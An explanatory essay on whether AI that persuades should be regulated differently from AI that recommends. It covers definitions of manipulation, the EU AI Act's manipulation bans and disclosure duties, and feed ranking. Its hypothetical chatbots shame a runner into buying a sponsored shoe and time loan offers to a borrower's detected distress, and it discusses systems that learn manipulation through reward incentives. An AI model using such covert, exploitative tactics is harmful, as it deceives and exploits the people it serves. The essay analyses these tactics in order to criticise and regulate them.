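# Should AI that persuades be regulated differently from AI that recommends?

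## What it means to recommend, to persuade and to manipulate

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks existing items, such as posts, products or videos, for a particular user. Recommender systems order the results in online shops and the feeds on social media, and have been in use for more than two decades. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that write their own text, now do some of the same work. People ask them what to buy, where to invest and what to think of a candidate, and get an argument instead of the list a shop or feed would give. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to write rules for both kinds of software. Whether the two need different rules depends on how each affects its users, and the meanings of "recommend", "persuade" and "manipulate" are less settled than they seem.

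A woman who has just started running wants help choosing shoes. A shop's website gives her a list of twenty pairs, ranked by how likely she is to click and buy. A chatbot argues for one pair, telling her that it has a wide toe box to suit the wide feet she mentioned, that it costs less than its rivals, and that the maker pays the chatbot's operator for each sale. Another chatbot uses her earlier messages, which suggest that she feels slow and heavy beside the rest of her running group. Without mentioning this, it tells her that serious runners soon move on from beginners' shoes and that people notice, then names the pair its sponsor wants to sell.

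The list is a recommendation. The case for the wide shoe is persuasion, an attempt to change someone's beliefs or choices by giving reasons, information or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh. The remark about serious runners is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, often without the person noticing. If the chatbot had falsely claimed that foot doctors recommend the shoe, that would have been deception, which means causing false beliefs by false or misleading statements, presentation or omission.

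The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes an old way of exploiting insecurity in its list of ten everyday tactics. It is called "negging", and it means making someone feel bad about herself, then presenting the choice you want her to make as a way to feel better. Software can detect insecurity without anyone meeting the person. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) recounts that an Australian newspaper obtained internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used such detection to target advertisements at teenagers, but it did not deny that it could detect these feelings.

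Scholars use "persuasion" in a broad and a narrow sense. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, written largely at Google DeepMind, use it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adopts the same usage. Susser and colleagues keep the word for influence by reasons that the listener can evaluate, and contrast it with manipulation. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but it can confuse a reader who moves between the papers, because much of what El-Sayed and colleagues describe as harm from persuasion is harm from what Susser and colleagues call manipulation. The narrower sense is more useful for a legal question that depends on the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

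### Why no single feature draws the line

The answers to the runner differ in four ways. They may serve her own goal or a sponsor's. The system may select existing items or compose a message. It may or may not adapt to her replies. She may or may not know that the answer is meant to influence her. A legislator could be tempted to base a rule on any one of these differences.

A sponsor's goal lay behind both the remark about serious runners and the argument about the wide shoe, but with the shoe she knew about the sponsor and could allow for it. Influence that serves the user's own goal can still be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical reasons to exercise but also uses body shaming, even though the client came to get fit. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen, in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), considers an app that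 uses peer pressure and emotive appeals to help people stop smoking. Cohen counts this as persuasion because the app serves the smoker's own goal and the smoker knows what it is doing, and both conditions are necessary.

Selection can influence people even though the system adds no words of its own. Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's researchers changed which of other people's posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Those who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer positive posts themselves. Composition can be harmless, and a chat window adds little persuasive effect by itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that products placed in a chat sold about as well as products placed in search results,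 as long as the model hadn't been told to persuade.

People usually fear that a chatbot will adapt to them, but a recommender system also adapts, using clicks and pauses instead of sentences. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation as such. Someone with a history of burnout deserves different reasons for taking a break than someone without one, and fitting arguments to the listener is part of arguing well. But the same ability makes fearmongering work better on an anxious person. A message can also mislead without adapting to anyone. One of Sunstein's examples is a hotel banner that advertises a room at $200 a night and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees.

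Awareness is the remaining test and comes closest to working, but it is hard to say what the person must be aware of. Cohen, borrowing from the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, separates the content of a message from the intent behind it. Images of diseased lungs that flash past too fast to see hide both, while a frightening label on a cigarette packet hides neither. A tobacco company that pays popular young people to show its cigarettes in their posts hides only the intent, which Cohen considers enough to make the practice manipulative. The runner with her ranked list is somewhere in between, because she knows the shop wants to sell but has no way of knowing why the third pair is ranked third. If this counts as covert influence, then nearly every recommender system in use is covert, and the test no longer helps to distinguish between them.

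### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". To be covert, the influence must be one that the target is unaware of and could not easily discover by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also helps distinguish manipulative nudges from other nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is laid out that steer people while leaving their options intact. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it gives people something to think about. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners do not notice, although Susser and colleagues add that a good enough purpose might justify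 it.

The second chatbot fits this account, but Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows two counterexamples from other philosophers. In one, a father who thinks New York too dangerous tells his adult daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she cancels her trip out of guilt. In the other, two colleagues are up for the same promotion, and one tries to make the other, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of drunkenness, without concealing why. Susser and colleagues argue that overt guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at covert ones, because an influence that people can see becomes one more thing for them to take into account. That may explain the father's case, but it does not explain the alcoholic's, because she sees what her colleague is doing and drinks anyway.

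Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the manipulator uses a method without regard to whether it shows the target any reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. This definition fits software well, since a ranking tuned only for clicks is tuned without regard to reasons. But it may be too broad, because it would make a great deal of ordinary ranking manipulative. Defining manipulation as hidden influence still appeals to researchers who have to measure it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulation in chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

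Sunstein defines manipulation by the damage it does to choice. In his broadest definition, it is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), was influence that does not "sufficiently" engage that capacity, and Cohen objects that this word leaves too much to the personal judgement of whoever applies it. The newer definition does cover the guilt-tripping father, and it explains the shoe case without any claim about what the runner noticed. The remark about serious runners triggers a quick, automatic reaction of shame, and the runner never properly makes the slower comparison of toe boxes and prices.

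Sunstein himself gives counterexamples to the formula that manipulation is a failure to respect people's capacity to deliberate. Condescending to people fails to respect that capacity but need not manipulate them, so the formula is too broad. It also has trouble with choices that people rightly make by feeling. Suppose a girl cries about her mother missing the school play. If the tears are real, the mother learns something she ought to know, and the girl isn't manipulating her. If the girl is faking them, she is manipulating her mother, though the mother's decision is equally deliberative in both cases. Graphic health warnings raise a similar problem for any view that equates manipulation with non-rational influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may teach a smoker nothing new and still do not seem plainly manipulative.

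Both accounts assume that the manipulator has a mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what could take the place of that mind when a system learns to manipulate without its designers intending it. They propose four elements to measure.

An *incentive* exists when changing the user would raise the reward that the system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues formalise this with a causal diagram. At step *t* the system observes the user's state *s<sub>t</sub>*, shows a post *a<sub>t</sub>* and receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*, for instance a click. If the system maximises the sum *r<sub>t</sub>* + *r<sub>t+1</sub>* + *r<sub>t+2</sub>* + …, there is a path from the current post, through the user's later states, to later rewards. The system can then increase its total reward by turning the user into someone who clicks more, or whose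 clicks are easier to predict. A system has *intent* if it reliably acts on such an incentive in a way that an observer can describe as reasoning or planning about the effect. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the hardest to define, because it needs a comparison with how the person would otherwise have developed. People change without any recommender system, and some changes that a system causes are good for them, as when a news service updates its readers' beliefs.

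An incentive to change people's beliefs is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system that chooses mathematics exercises has a strong incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without it, but that doesn't make it manipulative. Whether the definition should require intent is a harder question. A language model can pick up manipulative sales talk by imitating its training text, with no plan and no reward for selling, and the lack of intent doesn't help the customer. A definition that requires intent would exclude this model, but one that doesn't would include a system that stumbled on a harmful tactic once while trying actions at random. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it, but they still think precautions are warranted.

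The lack of a definition of manipulation is less of an obstacle to lawmaking than it may seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied questions it is often enough to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept can be defined precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right. Lawmakers do have to decide which kind of harm a statute should address.

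### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from AI persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how the system influenced them. If it bypassed or overrode their reasoning, or exploited a bias, it damaged their autonomy regardless of the outcome. Rational persuasion carries no process harm but can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always carries process harm and sometimes outcome harm too. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count sound reasons as rational persuasion if they are given in technical language that the listener cannot follow.

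The runner can suffer either harm without the other. She might buy the wide shoe for good and honest reasons and injure her knee in it, or buy the sponsor's shoe out of shame and love it for years. A rule about outcomes would cover the injury but not the shame that led her to buy the sponsor's shoe.

The usage policies of AI companies mostly target outcomes. For example, they forbid content that encourages self-harm, whatever technique the model uses. El-Sayed and colleagues call such policies "process-agnostic" and think they work well in clear cases. The policies fail in unclear cases, because the same advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. A regulator who looks at process can act without tracing what happened to each user, and will find wider agreement that the conduct is wrong. But real conversations mix reasons with pressure, as the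 fitness coach's do, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation "is hard to sustain in practice".

A more basic objection is that the process may do no harm at all. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a supporting example, in which a woman is wavering in her decision to leave an abusive partner and a friend manipulates her into sticking to it. Her autonomy seems to increase as a result. Many people would still think it better if the friend had found an honest way, and if they are right, something is wrong with the process even when it increases autonomy. Legislators do not need to settle what is wrong with it, but the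 objection has force against any law that is justified by lost autonomy without evidence of the loss.

### Three answers to the legal question

Louis Rosenberg, a technologist who has founded several companies, wants separate rules for conversational persuasion. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he compares a chatbot to a salesperson who notices a customer's hesitation and changes his approach. A chatbot can also draw on a stored profile of the customer and learn whether that person yields more readily to facts, emotional appeals or insecurity. At a minimum, Rosenberg wants to ban the use of real-time human feedback for persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues add support for his position, noting that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice and that no human reviews the enormous number of exchanges. But the ban is too broad. Read literally,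 it would outlaw the stop-smoking app, as well as a chatbot that replaces a bad argument with a better one after the user objects. It also would not cover hidden steering in a feed.

The opposite answer is to apply the same rules to every technology and judge each practice by its effect. Sunstein supports applying the same rules. He proposes a legal right against manipulation that covers AI, nudges and "sludge", the deliberate friction that makes a subscription hard to cancel. His test, however, still considers how the influence treats a person's powers of choice. Judging by effect is familiar from European consumer law, where the test is whether a practice causes "material distortion", meaning that it impairs informed choice enough to bring about a decision the person would not otherwise have made. The advantage of this answer is that a company cannot escape the rule by turning its list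 of recommendations into a chat, and the rule does not go out of date when interfaces change.

A test based on effect is difficult to prove, because somebody has to be able to observe the effect. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that courts ask how a reasonable person would take an advertisement, and that this question is harder to apply once a system aims a message at one individual at one moment of the day. The company may have produced so many versions that it can no longer reconstruct what any given customer saw.

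A third view is that recommender systems need stricter rules as well, because ranking by itself steers people. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this the "hypernudge" in 2017, a term Carroll and colleagues define as the dynamic and pervasive use of nudges that big data makes possible. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level nudges everyone the same way, while a feed orders items for each user and keeps changing the order based on what that user chooses. Users can also read an argument and dispute it, which they can't do with a ranking. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who depends on a search engine can choose only among the results it shows, which gives the engine a power closer to coercion than to manipulation.

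Defenders of ranking argue that every list must have some order, so choosing one on purpose should not be suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but a man is still not entitled to shove his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that deliberate steering needs a justification, but leaves open how often a shop or a feed has one. Carroll and colleagues warn against the most cautious position, which treats all intentional influence on users as manipulation, because it would also count a mathematics tutor as manipulative.

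Each of the three answers also needs a rule to put it into practice. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reviews the main candidates and finds gaps in all of them. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves helps people who would otherwise mistake a machine for a human, but people who know they are talking to a machine can still be swayed by it. A narrow truthfulness requirement bans false statements, while a broad one also bans misleading people with true statements. The narrow requirement is easier to implement, but it would allow the remark about serious runners. It would also allow an example from Carroll and colleagues, in which someone persuades a traveller not to fly by describing real recent crashes.

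Liability could make companies more careful, though Burtell and Woodside knew of no major case that had succeeded when they wrote. Advertising law already has detailed rules on deception, but the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal rules, does not evaluate "puffery" such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers know to discount such claims from an advertiser. They may be more inclined to believe the same claim from an assistant that has given them good advice for a year.

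Burtell and Woodside think that a general ban on persuasive AI would fail. Almost anything can persuade. Thailand's government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think well of the country, and a recommender system persuades people without using words. A ban broad enough to cover all such influence would include a large share of all AI, and a narrower one would have many loopholes. A ban would also apply only within a country's borders, though people there could still be reached by systems run from abroad, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose developer has released it openly. The European Union has nonetheless chosen a narrow ban, limited to manipulative practices that distort behaviour and threaten significant harm.

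## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that governs artificial intelligence in every sector of the EU economy. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine forbidden practices. The first is harmful manipulation and deception, in Article 5(1)(a), and the second is harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, in Article 5(1)(b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

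The bans are briefly worded and leave much open to interpretation. Two days after they took effect, the European Commission explained how it reads them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Until it does, national regulators and company lawyers have little other guidance.

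### Four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met. The technique must also plausibly lead to the change in behaviour, and that change to the harm.

The ban applies only if someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the provider, roughly the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, a business or public body that uses it in its work. Someone who uses a chatbot for purely private purposes has no duties as a deployer. The condition is easy to meet, and it does not separate software that recommends from software that persuades, because the Act lists recommendations among an AI system's possible outputs. The condition also covers general-purpose chatbots. The Commission expects their makers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and open-source systems are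 not exempt.

For the ban to apply, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act doesn't define these terms, so the Commission describes them itself. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. Examples include images that flash past too quickly to register, speech masked by other sounds, and designs that alter a user's sense of time and cause impatience. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, such as a chatbot imitating a relative's voice to run a scam. A language model's ordinary factual errors may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of areas such as health and elections.

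Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias, a psychological weakness or a situation that makes them easier to sway. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends the ban to cases where people notice the attempt but cannot resist it. In this respect the law is broader than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence. It could cover the case of the recovering alcoholic whose rival tempts her by drinking in front of her, if an AI system took the rival's place.

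The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, a test that consumer law already uses. It must "appreciably" impair informed choice and change the decision. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but if a system tailors its manipulation to one person, the Commission allows them to consider the effect on that person. This partly answers Lauren Willis's concern that a test built around a reasonable person suits mass advertising better than messages for one individual.

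Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on someone other than the user. The Commission would weigh how severe and lasting it is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count, while a chatbot that encourages self-harm meets the threshold.

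In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban requires both process harm and outcome harm, which excludes most everyday manipulation. The chatbot that shamed the runner into buying a sponsor's shoes may have used a manipulative technique, and she might not have bought them otherwise, but she lost only the price of a pair of shoes. The harm condition also exempts benign systems, such as the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Quitting is unpleasant for a while, but the Commission does not consider that discomfort significant harm.

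### Why intent is not required

The European Commission reads the ban as not requiring anyone to intend manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The text supports the Commission's reading, since a technique can qualify through its objective or its effect, so a provider's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. Even the objective may be the system's rather than the provider's, because under the Act AI systems can have implicit objectives that nobody programmed into them.

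The Commission's reasons are partly technical. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, a risk for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. It may also learn them through training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. If flattery or pressure wins better ratings, training will reinforce it. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result. The ban covers the chatbot if the provider has not taken suitable precautions, regardless of the provider's intent.

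Requiring proof of intent would also make the ban harder to enforce. As the Commission observes, companies seldom state a manipulative purpose in their manuals or sales material, so a regulator who had to prove one would depend on leaks and internal emails.

The Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour from the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. It also does not hold providers responsible for harm from causes they could not foresee or control, such as events in a user's private life. This makes the ban closer to negligence law than to fraud law, since a company's intent matters less than what harm it could have foreseen and what it did about it.

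Dropping the intent requirement broadens the ban, but the Commission wants regulators to read the Article 5 bans narrowly. It argues that breaching them interferes most with the freedoms of others and leads to the highest fines. Criminal courts similarly resolve doubts about a penal law in favour of the accused.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000.

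### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" makes them easier to exploit. The ban still requires material distortion and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. A regulator also does not have to show that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that this ability is already limited. One of the European Commission's examples is a toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The ban can apply even if a child understands what the challenges involve.

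The economic category covers people in extreme poverty and can cover temporary conditions such as unemployment or over-indebtedness. It does not cover loneliness or grievances, which anyone may experience, although a system that exploits those can still break the general ban in Article 5(1)(a). Targeting people by their phone model or the size of their city does not count either, because such facts reveal too little about whether someone belongs to a vulnerable group. If both bans seem to apply, the Commission considers whether the practice mainly relies on a technique that would work on anyone, which falls under Article 5(1)(a), or mainly targets a protected group, which falls under Article 5(1)(b).

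### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover persuasion, so regulators have to be able to tell it from manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines explain the difference in seven paragraphs. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about the system's objectives and lets people evaluate what they hear. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. It also tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion benefits both sides.

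Consent can affect whether a technique is lawful. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if its students know about them and have freely agreed. A company's persuasion is also more likely to be lawful if the company complies with other laws, such as data protection law.

The Commission's first example of persuasion is a recommender system. The Commission contrasts personalised recommendations "based on transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls" with a system that steers people's choices through imperceptible images. It therefore treats transparent recommendation as a form of persuasion, and distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. In principle, Article 5 applies in the same way whether a system influences people through a ranked list or an argument.

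The example covers a recommender system only if its algorithm is transparent and the user has some control. The runner's ranked list may meet neither condition, though that doesn't make it manipulative. The contrasting example, with pictures that nobody can consciously see, is so extreme that most commercial ranking falls between the two, and the guidelines give little help in classifying it.

A second pair of examples is more useful. In one, a company analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to support them better, which the Commission calls persuasion. In the other, an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which is manipulation. Both systems detect emotions, but only the second hides this from customers and uses it against them.

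Secrecy is the more reliable of these two signs. An honest salesman can disclose everything about an overpriced product and still profit from it, and it would be odd to call him a manipulator just because he gets the better bargain. The Commission describes persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties", which would exclude him if taken literally. It probably shouldn't be, since Recital 29 states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative. Banks may even use a client's age or economic situation when offering loans, if they comply with EU law and design the system to protect and support vulnerable clients.

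### A chatbot that sells loans

Suppose a lender's chatbot sells one-year loans of €2,000 at several times a bank's interest rate. A man whose car has broken down asks it about borrowing. The chatbot tells him that it is an AI working for the lender, states the interest rate and the total he would repay, and mentions that a bank may be cheaper. It also argues that with this loan he could have his car back by Friday. He borrows the money, and the repayments leave him behind on his rent for most of the year.

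Now suppose the lender changes the software but keeps the loan, the price and every statement about them. The chatbot also looks for signs of distress in the man's messages, such as a remark about his landlord or a run of short replies at two in the morning. In the afternoon, when he seems calm, it answers his questions and offers nothing. It makes its offer at night, when its estimate of his distress is highest, and he doesn't know the timing is deliberate.

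Both chatbots are AI systems that a business uses, so both meet the first condition. The harm is also the same, because he takes on the same debt and falls behind on the same rent, which a regulator could reasonably call significant. The chatbots differ in technique, since the open one gives him reasons he can check, while the other exploits his distress and hides that it is doing so, much like the Commission's secretive advertising system.

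The difference in technique also affects whether there is material distortion. With the open chatbot, the man may have chosen badly, but he knew what he was choosing. With the chatbot that hid its timing, a regulator could argue that the timing impaired his judgement and that he would have refused the same offer in the afternoon. The regulator would still need evidence, because a man who urgently needs his car might have borrowed at any hour. If the evidence is there, the hidden timing makes an otherwise lawful sale forbidden.

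Whether the ban applies also depends on what the chatbot sells. If it uses the same timing to sell a €15 food voucher, the manipulation is just as deliberate, but Article 5(1)(a) does not apply because nobody suffers significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) may apply even to the honest chatbot if the lender aims it at people it knows to be over-indebted, because that ban requires no hidden technique. The Commission gives the similar example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The man's distress alone would probably not bring him under Article 5(1)(b), since anyone can be distressed.

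### What the ban may miss

One objection is that nobody can be sure which techniques the ban covers. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation, and the Act does not define it. The Act relies on words of degree such as "appreciably", which could be criticised, as Cohen criticised Sunstein's "sufficiently", for leaving too much to the person applying them. The European Commission's guidelines do not fully solve the problem. Their examples of manipulative techniques are personalised messages and mood-altering sounds that influence people enough to cause significant harm, but harm is supposed to be a separate condition. Because the examples already include harm, they give a regulator little help in deciding whether timing offers to coincide with a person's distress is a manipulative technique.

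A vague definition has an advantage over a closed list of techniques, which would soon be out of date and would show companies what to avoid. Sunstein's view that an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right is somewhat persuasive, but less so for a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The instruction to interpret the ban narrowly also means that companies should get the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

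Causation is also difficult to prove. Imagine that 8 in 100 of the lender's customers accept a loan when the offer comes at a random time, and 14 in 100 accept when it is timed to their distress. If the timing never deters anyone, it accounts for 6 of those 14 loans. Nobody can tell which 6, and each of the 14 borrowers would more likely than not have taken the loan anyway. This would be a serious problem for a borrower who sued for damages.

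A regulator is in a better position, because the Commission asks only for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, and the effects need not have occurred yet. A comparison like this one could be enough, but the lender holds the figures. If the lender never ran the comparison or did not keep the results, the regulator would have to reconstruct how the system behaved. The Commission says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not make clear whether it should count for or against the company.

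The harm threshold is the ban's most serious weakness. A chatbot that manipulates a million people into paying €20 each for a useless service takes €20 million, though none of them loses much. In its guidelines, the Commission considers the number of people affected relevant to whether harm is significant, but it also insists that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On the most natural reading, a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse but cannot make trivial individual losses significant. Repeated small losses to the same person are more likely to qualify, because the guidelines count cumulative and frequent effects.

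Changed beliefs raise a similar problem. The Commission accepts that distortion can affect how people form opinions, but a regulator still has to link the changed opinion to significant harm. If a chatbot leaves someone with a worse opinion of immigrants or of a vaccine, the harm may come much later or through other people, or it may never come.

Defenders of the high threshold reply that the ban was never meant to replace other laws, which cover manipulation that falls below it. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so both the lender with the food vouchers and the company that collects €20 from a million people could face action under it. Data protection law limits what a company may infer from personal messages, and separate rules govern consumer credit. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids them to use deceptive design, although it would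 not normally cover a chatbot on a lender's own website.

This reply is convincing when AI is used to sell things, though Article 5 still adds something there. It lets a regulator act against a manipulative system when it enters the market, before anyone has bought anything, and the fines can be very large. The reply is less convincing outside commerce, because consumer law protects people as consumers, and a chatbot that promotes a cause or a sect may sell nothing. Article 5 covers that chatbot, but only if significant harm is likely. Non-commercial manipulation that does a little harm to each of many people may therefore fall outside both laws, unless it breaks the rules on personal data or political advertising.

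### Amendments and enforcement

EU lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change its two bans on manipulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

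The new bans are more precise than the manipulation bans. If a system's purpose is not to produce such material, its provider breaks the law only when that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The statute itself therefore protects careful providers, while for manipulation only non-binding guidelines do so. Regulators also do not have to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm. The manipulation bans could not simply copy this model, because a type of influence is harder to ban precisely than a type of image, but they could state what precautions a provider must take.

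National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of the Act, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a chatbot that a lender builds on another company's model.

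The Commission gained further powers over AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These maximum fines are lower than those for the practices that Article 5 forbids. If any authority has fined a company under the manipulation bans, the case has attracted little attention, and the Commission's interpretation of those bans remains largely untested.

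### The duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act is less demanding than Article 5 but covers many more systems, because it applies whether or not a system manipulates or harms people. It has applied since 2 August 2026. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a summary of the draft guidelines on Article 50 by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, divides the article into four duties, which fall on different companies.

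Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS assigns this duty to providers in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*. A lender that only uses someone else's chatbot does not have this duty, but one that puts the chatbot into service under its own name may count as the provider.

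Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that other software can detect, unless the system only assists with standard editing. According to Jarovsky, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The other two duties fall on deployers. Those who use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people concerned. Those who publish deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, sound or video that people could mistake for real, must label them. The same applies to certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Someone who makes a deepfake purely for private amusement is not a deployer, so has no such duty.

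On 20 July 2026, the European Commission approved the content of its guidance on these duties, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It postponed formal adoption until translations into all the EU's official languages were ready. The duties did not depend on the guidance and took effect two weeks after this approval.

Disclosure would do little for the man with the broken car. Both versions of the chatbot can tell him that they are AI, but as Burtell and Woodside point out, people can be swayed by a machine even when they know it is one. Article 50 does not require either version to explain why its offer came at two in the morning. The duty to disclose emotion recognition does not help him either, because the Act limits that term to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and this chatbot reads typed messages.

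The European Commission accepts that chatbots and deepfakes may distort people's behaviour even when they are labelled as AI, and says the Article 5 ban could still apply if its other conditions are met. Failing to label a deepfake can also count as a deceptive technique, so one omission can breach both Article 5 and the labelling requirement in Article 50.

Unlike Article 5, Article 50 distinguishes between systems by what they do. Its main duties concern software that converses with people or generates content. A feed that only ranks other people's posts generates nothing to mark or label and hardly converses with anyone, so Article 50 requires little or nothing of it. The EU's transparency rules for ranking are in the Digital Services Act.

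## Social media feeds and the rules for recommender systems

Software that only ranks other people's posts makes no arguments of its own. To test whether it still influences people, researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of social media users and then asked about their political views.

### How a feed chooses its posts

To build a feed, a platform first gathers candidate posts, usually including recent ones from accounts the user follows and strangers' posts that resemble what she has liked before. Machine-learning models then predict how she would react to each one. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, describes how Facebook puts thousands of signals, such as a user's location and the types of posts she has liked, into hundreds of models. One might predict whether she will share a post, and another how long she will spend on it. The platform combines the predictions into a score and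 sorts the posts by it. Along the way it applies rules, for instance to remove posts that are probably offensive or to keep a mix of photos, videos and text.

In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that reaction. Twitter, now X, published a set of its weights in spring 2023. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369.

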